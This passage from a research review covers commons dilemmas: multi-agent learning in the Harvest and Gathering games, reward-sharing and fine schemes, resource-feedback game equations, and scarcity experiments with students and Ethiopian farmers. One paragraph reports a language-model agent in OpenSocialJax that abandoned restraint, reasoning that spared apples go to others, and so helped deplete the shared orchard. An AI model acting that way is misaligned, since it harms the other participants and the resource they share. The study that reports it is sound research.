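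In the follow-up *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a coding agent redesigned the prompts, feedback and helper functions given to the program-writing model. All four runs with a four-agent version of Gathering reached about 2.5 apples per step, with nearly equal shares. Gallego points out that a single program controlling every agent has no rival to exploit, so the dilemma becomes a scheduling problem. These results show how much agents can gain from peace and planning, but not that selfish agents would arrive at either. Neither study varied the respawn time, so neither retests the link between scarcity and aggression.

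Researchers have moved towards resources that can run out. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine environments for studying sequential social dilemmas, including three versions of Harvest but not Gathering. This matters because cooperation in Gathering means only that an agent does not attack. Two agents that eat every apple as soon as it appears count as cooperative if they never fire the beam. If new apples depended on existing ones, the same two agents could exhaust the supply. Tagging, which is uncooperative in Gathering, can also help preserve the apples in Harvest. When Perolat and colleagues removed the beam, their Harvest agents used up the apples sooner.

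## How agents learn to exhaust a resource that regrows: the Harvest game

In Harvest, unlike in Gathering, a skilled agent can harm the orchard as well as its rivals, because an empty spot regrows only while there are apples nearby. Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents into such an orchard, and each learned separately to collect as many apples as it could for itself. As in Gathering, agents could tag each other with no direct reward or penalty. One hit removed an agent for 25 steps. The agents could not talk, bargain or make rules. The regrowth rule stayed the same throughout training, so changes in the outcome came from what the agents had learned.

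### One harvester, then twelve

Perolat and colleagues first trained an agent alone on a small map, where even a randomly moving agent sometimes ate every apple. The trained agent learned a near-optimal route and kept the apples growing. Like the sole owner of a pasture, a lone agent benefits from sparing the last apples because no one else can take them.

The twelve agents trained on a larger, open map that several agents together could strip of apples but a single agent could not. Apples stayed plentiful until about episode 900. At first the agents wandered at random and ate whatever they ran into, and the group's harvest was near its peak. They gradually learned to head for the densest patches. Tagging other agents gained them nothing, as in a Gathering orchard with plenty of apples, so they learned to stop.

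From about episode 900, the agents were harvesting apples faster than they could regrow. At the worst point, the orchard was bare about 500 steps into an episode, and the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when moving at random. The harvest fell because all the agents had become better at finding apples. One agent could not have prevented this by holding back, because the others would have eaten the apples it left.

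The recovery began around episode 1,500. With almost no apples left, firing now benefited the agents for the same reason as in Gathering. They first learned to fire when apples were very scarce, and later also fired when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

### Fewer harvesters, not gentler ones

Efficiency could rise while peace fell because each hit removes a harvester from the orchard for 25 steps. Suppose that, on average, four of the twelve agents are out at any time. That takes about 160 hits in a 1,000-step episode and leaves eight agents picking apples. Those eight can eat as fast as before with less risk of emptying the orchard.

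Perolat and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the training without the beam. Sustainability ended up considerably lower, and the agents often ate every apple before the episode was over. If the recovery had come from agents learning to leave apples alone, it should have happened without the beam too. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a study of reputation in Harvest, also attributes the recovery to agents excluding competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

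Exclusion may still encourage some restraint in the agents that remain, because an agent that spares an apple is more likely to eat what grows from it when it has fewer rivals. The average results for twelve agents do not separate this from the effect of simply having fewer agents, but an experiment with a single armed agent gives some indication.

### Territories and inequality

In that experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It kept to a smaller part of the map and collected more apples than the others, and it drove out intruders. Its territory usually stayed well stocked, while the other eleven stripped most of the remaining map. Perolat and colleagues compare this to private property, and point out that lobster fishers and participants in laboratory experiments have also divided shared resources into territories. Here, though, the agent could defend its territory only because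 the researchers had removed the other agents' ability to fire.

The next experiment let all twelve agents fire, on maps with four regions. On one map, walls enclosed each region except for a single entrance. Another had two more entrances per region, and a third had no inner walls. The easier it was to keep others out, the more unequal the harvests became. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time.

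On the basic single-entrance map, this early lead eventually faded. On a fourth map, where the apples in one corner stood closer together and therefore regrew faster, the other agents never caught up. Perolat and colleagues did not compare a map where apples were plentiful with one where they were scarce. The closest they came to varying the supply was this denser corner, which shows only that a richer patch can make inequality last.

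Agents can also end up with unequal returns without guarding anything. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes a four-agent Harvest in which the regrowth rule is the same for everyone, but two agents start near the apples and two start further away. When the agents were trained only for a good collective result, the nearer pair collected more. A learning rule that also accounted for fairness gave all four similar returns.

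### How to read a Schelling diagram

A two-by-two payoff matrix cannot describe a game with twelve players. Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram instead, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows what a player earns from each of two choices, depending on how many others make the cooperative one. The ten herders from the pasture example give these values, in euros:

| Other herders who hold back | Payoff from adding a cow | Payoff from holding back |
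|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −135 |
| 3 | −5 | −90 |
| 6 | 40 | −45 |
| 9 | 85 | 0 |

On a graph, each payoff column becomes a rising line, because each herder who holds back saves everyone else 15 euros. The line for adding a cow is always 85 euros above the line for holding back, so every herder adds one, and the equilibrium is at the left edge, where nobody holds back. A third line shows the group's average payoff, which in the pasture is highest at the right edge, where all ten hold back.

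The Harvest diagram compares a policy that tags other agents with one that does not. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent earned a higher return by tagging, however many others tagged, so in equilibrium all twelve tag. But the group's average return was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers, so, unlike in the pasture, the group does best when some agents make the aggressive choice. Five taggers may remove enough harvesters to protect the apples, while additional taggers mostly waste time they could spend picking.

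The incentives also changed during training. After 500 episodes, each agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others. After 3,000 episodes, when there were more than five non-taggers, another agent's switch to not tagging raised the taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers. Taggers can probably drive the new non-tagger away from their apples, whereas the other non-taggers have to share with it. As with the payoff matrix for Gathering, these results hold only for the policies that the researchers sampled.

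### More harvesters in the same orchard

The experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* started with one agent in a Harvest orchard and added others one by one, up to seven, without changing how the apples regrew. The lone agent collected more apples than any group did in total. Groups of two to four still did well in all five training runs. With five or more agents, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate every apple and nothing could regrow.

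Adding agents to the same orchard makes apples scarcer but, as with the herders, it also weakens each agent's reason for restraint. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot show which caused the collapse. Slowing regrowth while keeping the number of agents fixed would help separate the two effects, and the researchers suggest studying scarcity this way in future work.

### Rewards that produce restraint

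The same researchers then had the seven agents share their rewards. Each agent kept a fraction of what it earned and divided the rest equally among the other six. When agents kept 1/3, each of the others received 1/9, so an agent valued its own apple three times as much as another agent's. The group's total reward then averaged 295. When agents kept about 0.29, and so valued their own apples 2.5 times as much, the average rose to 540, and sharing more did not raise it further.

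These agents had already learned to be greedy before they began to share rewards. Agents that had previously trained only alone learned restraint even when they kept slightly more than 0.29 of their rewards, though they took longer. How much sharing a group needs therefore depends partly on what its members have already learned.

In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on three maps, again with seven agents. One map is open. The other two have rooms with one or two entrances, which agents can defend with a beam. Each agent valued its own apple at 1, and the table shows the mean return for different values it placed on another agent's apple.

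| Value of another agent's apple | Open map | Rooms with one entrance | Rooms with two entrances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 | 342 |

A value of 0.25 made almost no difference on the open map but nearly tripled the return in the rooms with one entrance. Guo and colleagues explain that restraint is harder to learn when nothing divides the orchard, and their Schelling diagrams support this. On the open map, a single selfish agent could severely harm the other six by eating the last apple in one patch after another. In the rooms with one entrance, more than one selfish agent was needed to do that much harm, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

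The two studies differ on whether a selfish agent gains from exploiting a restrained group. In the earlier one, a selfish agent did better however many others held back. In SocialJax, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others did, perhaps because a selfish agent destroyed so many patches that it ran short of apples too. A fully restrained group could therefore stay that way in SocialJax but not in the earlier version. Valuing another's apple at 0.4 was enough sharing in the earlier study, but on the SocialJax open map even 0.5 gave only two thirds of the best return. The studies used different maps and training methods, so neither figure applies to Harvest in general.

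Apples also regrow more slowly in SocialJax than in the 2017 orchard. In an empty spot with one apple nearby, a new apple takes 1,000 steps on average to grow, compared with 100 in Perolat and colleagues' orchard. But Guo and colleagues used the same regrowth rule in all three maps and did not test the effect of changing it.

Language models can be just as vulnerable to greedy partners. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues placed one Claude Opus 5.5 agent among four other models. This mixed group emptied its orchard as fast as teams of the weaker models, and far sooner than all-Claude teams. The Claude agent soon stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote, "Apples held back mostly go to others". The hidden regrowth rules differ between episodes, but the main results do not compare fast regrowth with slow.

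### Altruism or fairness?

Sharing rewards gives an agent a reason to care how much the others get. A designer could instead make agents care about equality, but that does little for the apples. The agents in Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, had both motives. With two agents, each maximises

$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

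where the two R terms are the future rewards of the agent and its partner. The number α is the weight on the agent's own reward, so a low α means more altruism. With ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, and lower values of ρ favour equal outcomes. Suppose that α is 0.5. Returns of 8 and 2 are then worth 5 if ρ = 1 but only 4.5 if ρ = 0.5, while returns of 5 and 5 are worth 5 in both cases.

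Two agents with α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6 reached an efficiency of 0.72, compared with 0.49 for two selfish agents. The selfish pair's harvest rose early in training and then fell, much as it had in the group of twelve. The fall shrank as Wei and colleagues lowered α, and eventually disappeared. In a group of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even ρ = −10 reduced the fall without eliminating it.

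The selfish agents already had an equality score of 0.99. Two agents that strip an orchard together can end up with equal shares of a poor harvest, so a preference for equality gives them little reason to stop. The evidence is limited because the Harvest comparison used a single random seed and the tests of altruism and fairness used groups of different sizes. Regrowth stayed at its default setting.

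SocialJax has a similar result. Guo and colleagues gave agents a target for the ratio between the others' average reward and their own, and lowered their reward when they missed it. On the open map, agents that aimed for equal rewards had a return of 68, slightly below the 80 for agents that pursued only their own reward. The return was 238 when agents aimed for the others to get about 2.4 times as much as they did.

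Agents can also hold back too much. Fully altruistic agents avoided picking apples so that others could have them. They left about 38 apples on the open map, compared with 24 for agents that shared one common reward, but their return was only 255, compared with 420. If cooperation were measured by the number of apples left, the altruistic agents would rank higher despite their lower return.

### When rewards or supplies change

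Schemes that share or adjust rewards can fail if the size of the rewards changes during training. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme called DRIVE, designed to avoid this. When an agent does at least as well as its network predicted, it reports its reward to the agents in view. Each of them replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and a replying agent subtracts the lowest reply it has given from its own.

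In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the Gathering section, a defector gets 4 and its victim gets 0. The victim replies with 0 − 4 = −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the victim with 4. Cooperating now gives a higher reward in every case, 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 4 instead of 1 against a defector. If all rewards become ten times larger, the replies do too, so the scheme needs no adjustment.

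Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in Harvest with twelve agents, whose rewards grew steadily, shrank towards zero, jumped in steps or oscillated during training. DRIVE kept sustainability about as high as it had been with constant rewards, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. A rival scheme with payments of a fixed size did slightly better when rewards were constant, but when rewards changed, it worked only if they grew steadily. Altmann and colleagues present such changes as a model of shifting supply and demand, among other things, but the apples regrew by the 2017 rule throughout, so only their value changed. DRIVE also relies on honest reports, and an agent that never reports its reward avoids the penalty.

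In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) recorded 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random around a tree with 16 apples. Halfway through each episode, the researchers removed some of the apples. They ranked the episodes by resilience, meaning how well consumption, remaining apples, equality and waiting times held up after the removal. From this ranking they derived a reward function that gives higher totals to more resilient episodes. They then trained new agents on a mixture of this shared reward and the usual reward for eating.

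The test episodes lasted up to 5,000 steps and included three shocks. Apples disappeared at step 1,250, regrowth slowed temporarily from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to 3,900. The trained agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, far less often than agents with only the usual reward. They also ate more apples overall. In a larger orchard with four agents and one shock, the trained agents ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 for agents with the usual reward.

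Scarcity therefore varied within each episode, but all the groups went through the same shocks. The experiment shows that these agents can survive a shortage, but it doesn't show how the severity of the shortage affects their behaviour. The researchers also chose the reward function from 27 versions, rejecting some in which the apples survived mainly because the agents hardly ate.

### Populations that never start over

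In all of these orchards, the apples return when a new episode starts, so agents can ruin the resource thousands of times while they learn. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) removed these resets in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*. Thousands of simulated creatures lived on one large map for a million steps and received no reward. Those that kept up their energy by eating reproduced, passing on their neural networks with small random changes, and those that ran out of energy died.

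At first, resources were abundant and fast-moving creatures did well. Their population grew until it had eaten nearly everything. Then a second type became more common. These creatures stayed beside a patch, ate occasionally, and let the resource spread. The two types coexisted. Neither had a beam to remove competitors, but their numbers fell when food ran short.

Scarcity varied in this world because resources regrew faster in the south of the map than in the north and the size of the population kept changing. Hamon and colleagues also varied it deliberately by placing 50 evolved creatures, one at a time, in small test areas with different amounts of food. They measured how often each creature ate when food was in view. Nine of the 50 ate more greedily when food was scarce than when it was plentiful, and the others showed no significant difference.

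Hamon and colleagues suggest that waiting is less worthwhile where resources are sparse, because sparse resources also spread slowly. This fits the earlier calculation that slow regrowth makes it more tempting to take the last units of a resource. But nothing regrew in the test areas, so the nine creatures must have been responding to how much food they could see. They also responded to rivals. When Hamon and colleagues let the creatures reproduce during a test, each ate more on average once newcomers appeared, although the group later slowed down again.

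The population survived in only two of the five simulations and collapsed after several generations in the other three. The behaviour described here comes from one of the two simulations in which it survived.

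## How the state of the resource changes the incentive to cooperate

In Harvest, tagging became advantageous only after the agents had depleted the apples. Their behaviour changed the resource, and that changed which behaviour was advantageous. Mathematicians study this kind of loop in feedback-evolving games, which leave out maps, beams and individual apples. Each user either restrains itself or uses the resource heavily, so mathematicians can work out exactly when the resource survives.

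### Two linked equations

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, consider a very large population whose members meet in random pairs. Let x be the share of restrained users and n the richness of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). As in the Gathering matrix, two restrained users get R each and two heavy users get P each. In a mixed pair, the heavy user gets T and the restrained one S. Each payoff has one value for a depleted resource (subscript 0) and another for a rich one (subscript 1), and users receive a mixture of the two in proportion to n:

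$$A(n) = (1-n)\begin{pmatrix} R_0 & S_0 \\ T_0 & P_0 \end{pmatrix} + n\begin{pmatrix} R_1 & S_1 \\ T_1 & P_1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A user's partner is restrained with probability x, so restrained and heavy users earn on average

$$\pi_C = xR(n) + (1-x)S(n), \qquad \pi_D = xT(n) + (1-x)P(n)$$

where R(n) and the others are the mixed payoffs. Behaviour and resource then change at the rates

$$\varepsilon\,\dot{x} = x(1-x)\,(\pi_C - \pi_D)$$

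$$\dot{n} = n(1-n)\,\big(\theta x - (1-x)\big)$$

In the first equation, restraint spreads when it has a higher payoff than heavy use. One interpretation is that users copy others who get higher payoffs. The factor x(1 − x) makes the change slow when either type is rare, because there are few examples to copy. When ε is small, behaviour changes quickly compared with the resource.

In the second equation, θ is the rate at which restrained users restore the resource, divided by the rate at which heavy users deplete it. The resource grows when x is above 1/(1 + θ), which is one third if θ = 2. As in the logistic rule, the factor n(1 − n) makes growth fastest when the resource is half full. With enough restrained users, the resource can recover from any level above zero.

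### The cycle

In the first example from Weitz and colleagues, players face a Prisoner's Dilemma when the resource is rich (R = 3, T = 5, S = 0, P = 1). When the resource is depleted, the two behaviours swap payoffs, so restraint yields 5 instead of 3 against a restrained partner and 1 instead of 0 against a heavy user. Restraint has the higher payoff whenever n, the state of the resource from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich), is below one half.

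Suppose the resource is nearly full and most users are restrained. Heavy use is more rewarding, so it spreads, and the resource starts to shrink once fewer than a third of users are restrained. When the resource falls below half, restraint becomes more rewarding and starts to spread, but the resource keeps shrinking until more than a third of users are restrained again. It then recovers, and once it is above half, heavy use becomes more rewarding and the cycle repeats.

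With these mirror-image payoffs, the cycle repeats forever at the same size, which depends on the starting point. Other payoffs can make the swings die out or grow. Weitz and colleagues call the growing swings an oscillating tragedy of the commons, because the resource is depleted again each time it recovers.

### When the resource survives

The outcome depends on θ and four differences between payoffs:

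| | Partner is restrained | Partner is a heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from restraint, depleted resource | v = R₀ − T₀ | u = S₀ − P₀ |
| Gain from heavy use, rich resource | a = T₁ − R₁ | b = P₁ − S₁ |

Both a and b are positive, since heavy use pays when the resource is rich. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, put the conditions in compact form. The resource settles at a steady level above zero if

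$$u > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -\theta u < v < \frac{a}{b}\,u$$

If u is positive, the swings grow when v is above (a/b)u and stay the same size when v equals (a/b)u. In all other cases the resource collapses. The first two examples below come from Weitz and colleagues, with θ = 2. The third comes from a later model of fines, before anyone pays a fine.

| Outcome | Depleted: R, T, S, P | Rich: R, T, S, P | u, v | a, b |
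|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady resource | 3.5, 2, 1, 0.05 | 4, 7, 1, 2 | 0.95, 1.5 | 3, 1 |
| Growing swings | 3.5, 2, 1, 0.75 | 4, 4.5, 1, 1.25 | 0.25, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.25 |
| Collapse | 3, 4.5, 2, 2.5 | 3.5, 5, 2, 3 | −0.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 1 |

The first two rows differ because users switch behaviour at different resource levels. In the second row, a population of heavy users gains from restraint only once n falls below 0.5, and a restrained population gains from heavy use only once n rises above 0.75. Each behaviour therefore lasts until the resource has changed a lot. In the first row, heavy users gain from restraint once n falls below 0.49, and restrained users gain from heavy use once n rises above 0.33. Between those levels neither behaviour can take over completely, and the resource settles at about 0.40 with a third of users restrained.

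The one-third share of restrained users does not depend on the payoffs, because the resource stops changing only when that share, x, equals 1/(1 + θ). A higher reward for restraint therefore leaves more of the resource but no more restrained users. How fast users change their behaviour doesn't affect the type of outcome. Weitz and colleagues varied ε from 0.1 to 10 and found that this did not change whether the system settled at a steady level or went into growing swings.

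In theory, growing swings in an infinite population never end, and the population spends longer and longer near each extreme. Lin and Weitz (2019), in *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, simulated 10,000 individuals, and the swings ended when chance eliminated one of the two behaviours. A resource could be lost even sooner if it has a threshold below which it cannot recover, as the GovSim lake does at 5% of capacity.

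The condition u > 0 means that a user of a depleted commons must do better by showing restraint even when the other user exploits it heavily. If users do better by showing restraint only when others do too, the depleted state is a Stag Hunt, and the resource collapses from every mixed starting point. This happens because heavy use takes over while the resource is rich, and afterwards nobody gains by being the first to cut back.

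Even a positive u may not be enough for the resource to recover. With θ = 2, u = 1 and v = −3, a quarter of users stay restrained after the resource has run out, but it recovers only if more than a third do.

### Copying others or comparing payoffs

The equation for x assumes imitation. Paarporn (2023), in *The madness of people*, replaced it with logit learning, in which users compare what the two options pay and choose restraint with probability

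$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_C - \pi_D)}}$$

The number β measures how rational they are. At β = 0 they toss a coin, and at a very high β they almost always pick the option that pays more. Paarporn's example has a Stag Hunt in the depleted state, with u = −0.5, v = 1.5, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and θ = 0.8. Imitation leads to collapse from every mixed start. Logit learning has several outcomes:

| β | Outcome |
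|---|---|
| below 0.37 | collapse |
| 0.37 to 5.68 | steady resource |
| 5.68 to about 7.84 | cycles of a fixed size |
| above about 7.84 | collapse |

In the steady range, the resource level rises with β, from 39% of the maximum at β = 1 to 57% at β = 5. Near the top of the cycling range, some starting points lead to cycles and others to collapse. The upper limit of 7.84 comes from simulations, while Paarporn derived the other two limits mathematically.

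Moderately rational users can restore the resource here because they sometimes choose restraint even when heavy use would be better for them. In a depleted commons, restraint becomes the better choice for a user once more than 25% of users are restrained, and the resource recovers once more than 56% are. Among users who choose almost at random, about 50% are restrained, slightly too few for recovery. Somewhat more rational users notice that restraint is better for them, and the restrained share passes 56%. Highly rational users nearly all choose heavy use while the resource is rich, so fewer than 25% are restrained when it runs out, and heavy use is still the better choice for each user.

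This result shows that payoffs alone do not determine whether a commons survives, since the same payoffs led to collapse under one learning rule and a steady resource under another. It does not mean that smarter agents always do worse, because logit learners need to know the current payoffs of both options, whereas the Harvest agents had to learn the value of their actions from their own rewards.

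### Several populations, one resource

Neighbouring countries may share a fishery but regulate it differently. Vahmian and Paarporn model one responsible population, whose payoffs would lead it to sustain the resource if no other population used it, and several greedy ones, whose members never gain from restraint. Each greedy population has a leader who chooses how fast its members extract, and the leader's payoff is that rate multiplied by the resulting resource level.

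Let E be the total extraction rate of the greedy populations. The responsible population restores the resource at rate θ if all its members are restrained and depletes it at rate α if none are. If E is above θ, the resource collapses. Otherwise, it can hold steady only if the share of restrained users in the responsible population is

$$x = \frac{\alpha + E}{\alpha + \theta}$$

With α = 0.4 and θ = 1, this share is 29% if the greedy populations take nothing, 64% if E = 0.5 and 100% if E = 1, so the responsible population has to hold back more when the others take more.

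As the number of greedy populations grows, each takes less but their total approaches the most that the resource can bear. The resource level then depends on v, the gain from restraint in the depleted state when one's partner is also restrained. In Vahmian and Paarporn's example, where a = 2.1, the resource stays at 28% of its maximum when v = 0.8, however many greedy populations there are. It falls to about 9% when v = 0.2 and approaches zero when v = −1. The sign of v matters because under this pressure nearly everyone in the responsible population must be restrained, so restrained users mostly meet each other.

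This also explains why, in the earlier two-population model from *Two competing populations with a common environmental resource* (Paarporn and Nelson, 2024), extra rewards for mutual restraint raised the resource level far more than extra rewards for restraint towards heavy users. The responsible population in that model already had a positive u, so the result does not contradict the need for a positive u.

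The resource is less secure than it appears from these figures. When v is high, the greedy leaders push E exactly to θ, so any further extraction destroys the resource. The model also has infinitely many equilibria in which the resource is already lost. For example, if three greedy populations extract at 0.6 each, none can save the resource alone, because the other two still extract 1.2 in total. Vahmian and Paarporn set these equilibria aside and assume each leader can see what all the others extract.

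### Rewards and fines between repeated partners

The users in these models do not remember their partners, but in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the same two players meet repeatedly and respond to each other's past behavior. A strategy has two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat is p = 1 and q = 0. The whole population uses one strategy until a slightly different one earns more and replaces it. The resource grows when p + q is above 1.

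Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and gives the partner a benefit, which is larger when the resource is rich. Outside authorities reward a player who cooperates with a defector and fine a player who defects against a cooperator. In a depleted commons, u is then the reward minus c, and v is the fine minus c. Mandal and colleagues found that the reward in the depleted state must exceed c to rule out collapse from every starting strategy, which is again the condition u > 0. A fine alone cannot meet this condition, because two players who defect against each other are not fined.

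Repeated meetings also make it possible to keep the resource at its maximum. Some strategies close to tit-for-tat do this whatever the reward and fine. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, the resource cannot stay at its maximum, because heavy use always gives a player a higher payoff than restraint when the resource is full. With repeated partners, a player who defects risks losing the other's cooperation in the next round.

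Incentives can still produce cycles. In one example, c is 1 and the fine in the depleted state is 1.6. With a reward of 1.5, the strategies and the resource oscillate indefinitely, but with a reward above 1.6 they settle down. The model doesn't include the cost of these rewards, which might be hardest to pay when the resource has run out.

### Does restraint pay when the resource is depleted?

The optimistic results for users without repeated partners depend on restraint becoming worthwhile for each individual as the resource runs out. This condition is hard to meet. In the pasture example, an extra cow earns its owner 100 euros and does 150 euros of damage, but the owner is one of ten herders and bears only 15 euros of it. Restraint would pay only if the damage rose above 1,000 euros or the cow's earnings fell below 15. Overgrazing may make everyone poorer long before either happens.

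Scarcity may favour cooperation for some resources. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, point out that the relative reward of intensive fishing depends on how many fish there are. If fish become so hard to find that a large boat no longer covers its fuel, light fishing is more profitable. But scarcity can raise the price of fish enough to keep the large boat at sea. Weitz and colleagues give the example of bacteria that spend energy making a shared nutrient, which may have an advantage when that nutrient is scarce. A government can also create the incentive through a policy that scarcity triggers, such as a subsidy for restraint during a shortage.

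Other evidence suggests that scarcity can weaken the incentive to cooperate. Slow regrowth makes it more tempting to take the last units of a resource, and a user who needs a fixed minimum to survive may be unable to hold back. If people do restrain themselves when supplies run short, they may be acting out of concern for the group rather than for private gain.

Whether the resource survives also depends on who meets whom. When Lin and Weitz placed users on a grid where they met only their neighbours, restrained users formed clusters, and the resource could survive even if the depleted state was a Stag Hunt. If the depleted state was a game of Chicken, however, the grid made survival less common. The introduction to *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026) likewise describes the combined effect of networks and feedback as dependent on the model's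 details.

If heavy use has the higher payoff in both the rich and depleted states, the resource collapses unless something changes the payoffs. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) compares fining all heavy users when the resource is rich with fining them when it is depleted. Each fine phases in gradually as n changes. The table applies the paper's formulas to the collapse example above, with θ = 0.2, which means the resource grows only if more than 83% of users restrain their use.

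| Full fine | Fine for a rich resource | Fine for a depleted resource |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | collapse | half of users restrained, but resource stays depleted |
| 2 | full resource or collapse, depending on the start | resource settles at 32% |
| 3 | full resource or collapse, depending on the start | resource settles at 54% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that authorities should impose fines while the resource is still healthy. This is good advice for a commons already in good condition. In one of their simulations, a population that started with 90% restrained users and a resource at 70% reached full cooperation, while one that started with 35% restrained users and a resource at 30% collapsed. A fine designed for a rich resource cannot rescue a depleted one because it hardly applies at low resource levels. A fine designed for a depleted resource can rescue it, but leaves it well below its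 maximum. Authorities could avoid choosing between the two with a constant fine above 1.5, which in this example would make restraint the better choice for each user at every level of the resource.

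## What people do when a shared resource becomes scarce

In the models of Weitz and colleagues, a depleted commons recovers only if restraint becomes worthwhile as the resource runs out. Researchers have tested what people do, using students at computers, farmers cutting imaginary trees, and villages that have been short of water for half a century. When the resource is scarce, some groups take less, others take more, and a few become better at working together. These results differ partly because the researchers varied different things and defined cooperation differently.

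### Three starting stocks

Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau (2007), in *Environmental versus Human-Induced Scarcity in the Commons*, asked whether people treat a naturally poor resource differently from one that they have run down themselves. They put 96 students into groups of four and did not let them communicate. Each group started with a pool of 2,400, 1,200 or 600 points and played for up to 20 rounds. In every round, each student divided 20 points between projects A and B. Each point put into A earned the student 2 points and removed 3 from the pool, while each point put into B earned 1 and added 0.75. If the pool ran out, the game ended early. If it didn't, the four students shared the points left in it.

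Moving a point from project B to project A earns a student 1 extra point and shrinks the pool by 3.75 points. If the pool lasts to the end, the student bears 0.94 of that loss and the other three students bear 2.81, so the student gains only about 0.06 points overall. For the pool to last all 20 rounds, a group could put an average of 12, 8 or 6 points per person into project A, depending on the pool's starting size.

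Students with smaller pools took less, and average use stayed close to these limits in all three conditions. Still, four of the eight groups in each condition exhausted their pool early, so students with smaller pools had cut back only enough to match the failure rate of those with larger ones. Eight groups per condition are too few to show that the starting stock makes no difference to survival, because four failures out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

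During the game, students took somewhat less when the pool was low, but they took more after a round in which their own group had shrunk it and less after a round of growth. For a given pool size, a loss of 100 points led each student to take 1 to 3 points more in the next round, depending on the statistical method. A pool that had started to shrink or grow therefore tended to keep doing so.

Students who started with a rich pool were also slow to adapt as it shrank. When the pool held 20 to 30 points for each remaining round, they put an average of 14.1 points into project A, compared with 6.9 for students who started with the poorest pool. Some of this gap arises because only heavy users could run a rich pool down that far. But Osés-Eraso and colleagues also compared each student's choices with that student's earlier ones, which removes fixed differences in greed. Students who started with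 a rich pool still barely cut back as it shrank.

### Forest users in Ethiopia

Farmers who depend on a forest may behave differently from students. In *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*, Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau (2015) had Ethiopian forest users play a game about cutting trees in a communal forest. Players who faced scarcity cooperated less than those with a fuller forest. The players with a fuller forest seemed more likely to establish a norm of holding back when others did. Men in particular overharvested when trees were scarce.

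Electing a leader raised cooperation at both levels of supply. When trees were plentiful, imposed sanctions weakened people's own motivation to hold back, an effect economists call crowding out. Gatiso and colleagues did not find this effect under scarcity, possibly because people were showing less voluntary restraint to begin with. Even under scarcity, elections worked far better than sanctions.

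In *When Needs Change Norms*, Suri, Börner and colleagues (2026) put pressure on players' income without changing the forest. They recruited 162 male farmers in Ethiopia's Oromia region to play in 54 groups of three. Each group started with 100 trees, the most its forest could hold. In each of five rounds, a farmer could cut up to 7 trees at 2 points each and had to pay 8 points in living costs. The forest then grew by 10%, so a group could cut 9 trees a round without shrinking it. At the end, each remaining tree earned the group 4 points to share equally.

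During these five rounds, each farmer also received 8 points of outside income per round, enough to cover the living costs. The researchers then refilled the forest and withdrew this income for another five rounds. They reminded half of the groups of local norms. Before the game, these groups heard a recording of neighbours discussing how to look after the forest, and before each set of rounds they stated the most that anyone should cut. The table shows the average number of trees a group cut per round.

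| | With outside income | Without outside income |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Reminder | 7.1 | 9.1 |

Losing the income raised the harvest by about two trees with or without the reminder, although it did not change what a farmer gained by cutting one more tree. Across all groups, the forest ended up about 10.5% smaller than in the rounds with income. Farmers may have been trying to cover their living costs every round, which takes four trees each, or 12 per group. Groups without a reminder cut close to that number, 11.7. They did not need to cover their costs every round. A group that cut 9 trees a round would have lost 2 points per person each round but gained 133 per person at the end, although a household that has to buy food this week cannot wait for such a payment.

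The loss of income also changed what farmers considered acceptable. On average, they first said that nobody should cut more than 2.6 trees, but later raised this to 3.5, above the sustainable 3. Suri and colleagues conclude that the reminder did not increase cooperation after the loss. By their own estimates, however, groups with the reminder still cut about 2.5 fewer trees per round than groups without it. The harvest rose despite the reminder, but from a lower level. The rounds without income always came second, so some of the increase may be due to playing the game again.

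### Sharing a canal

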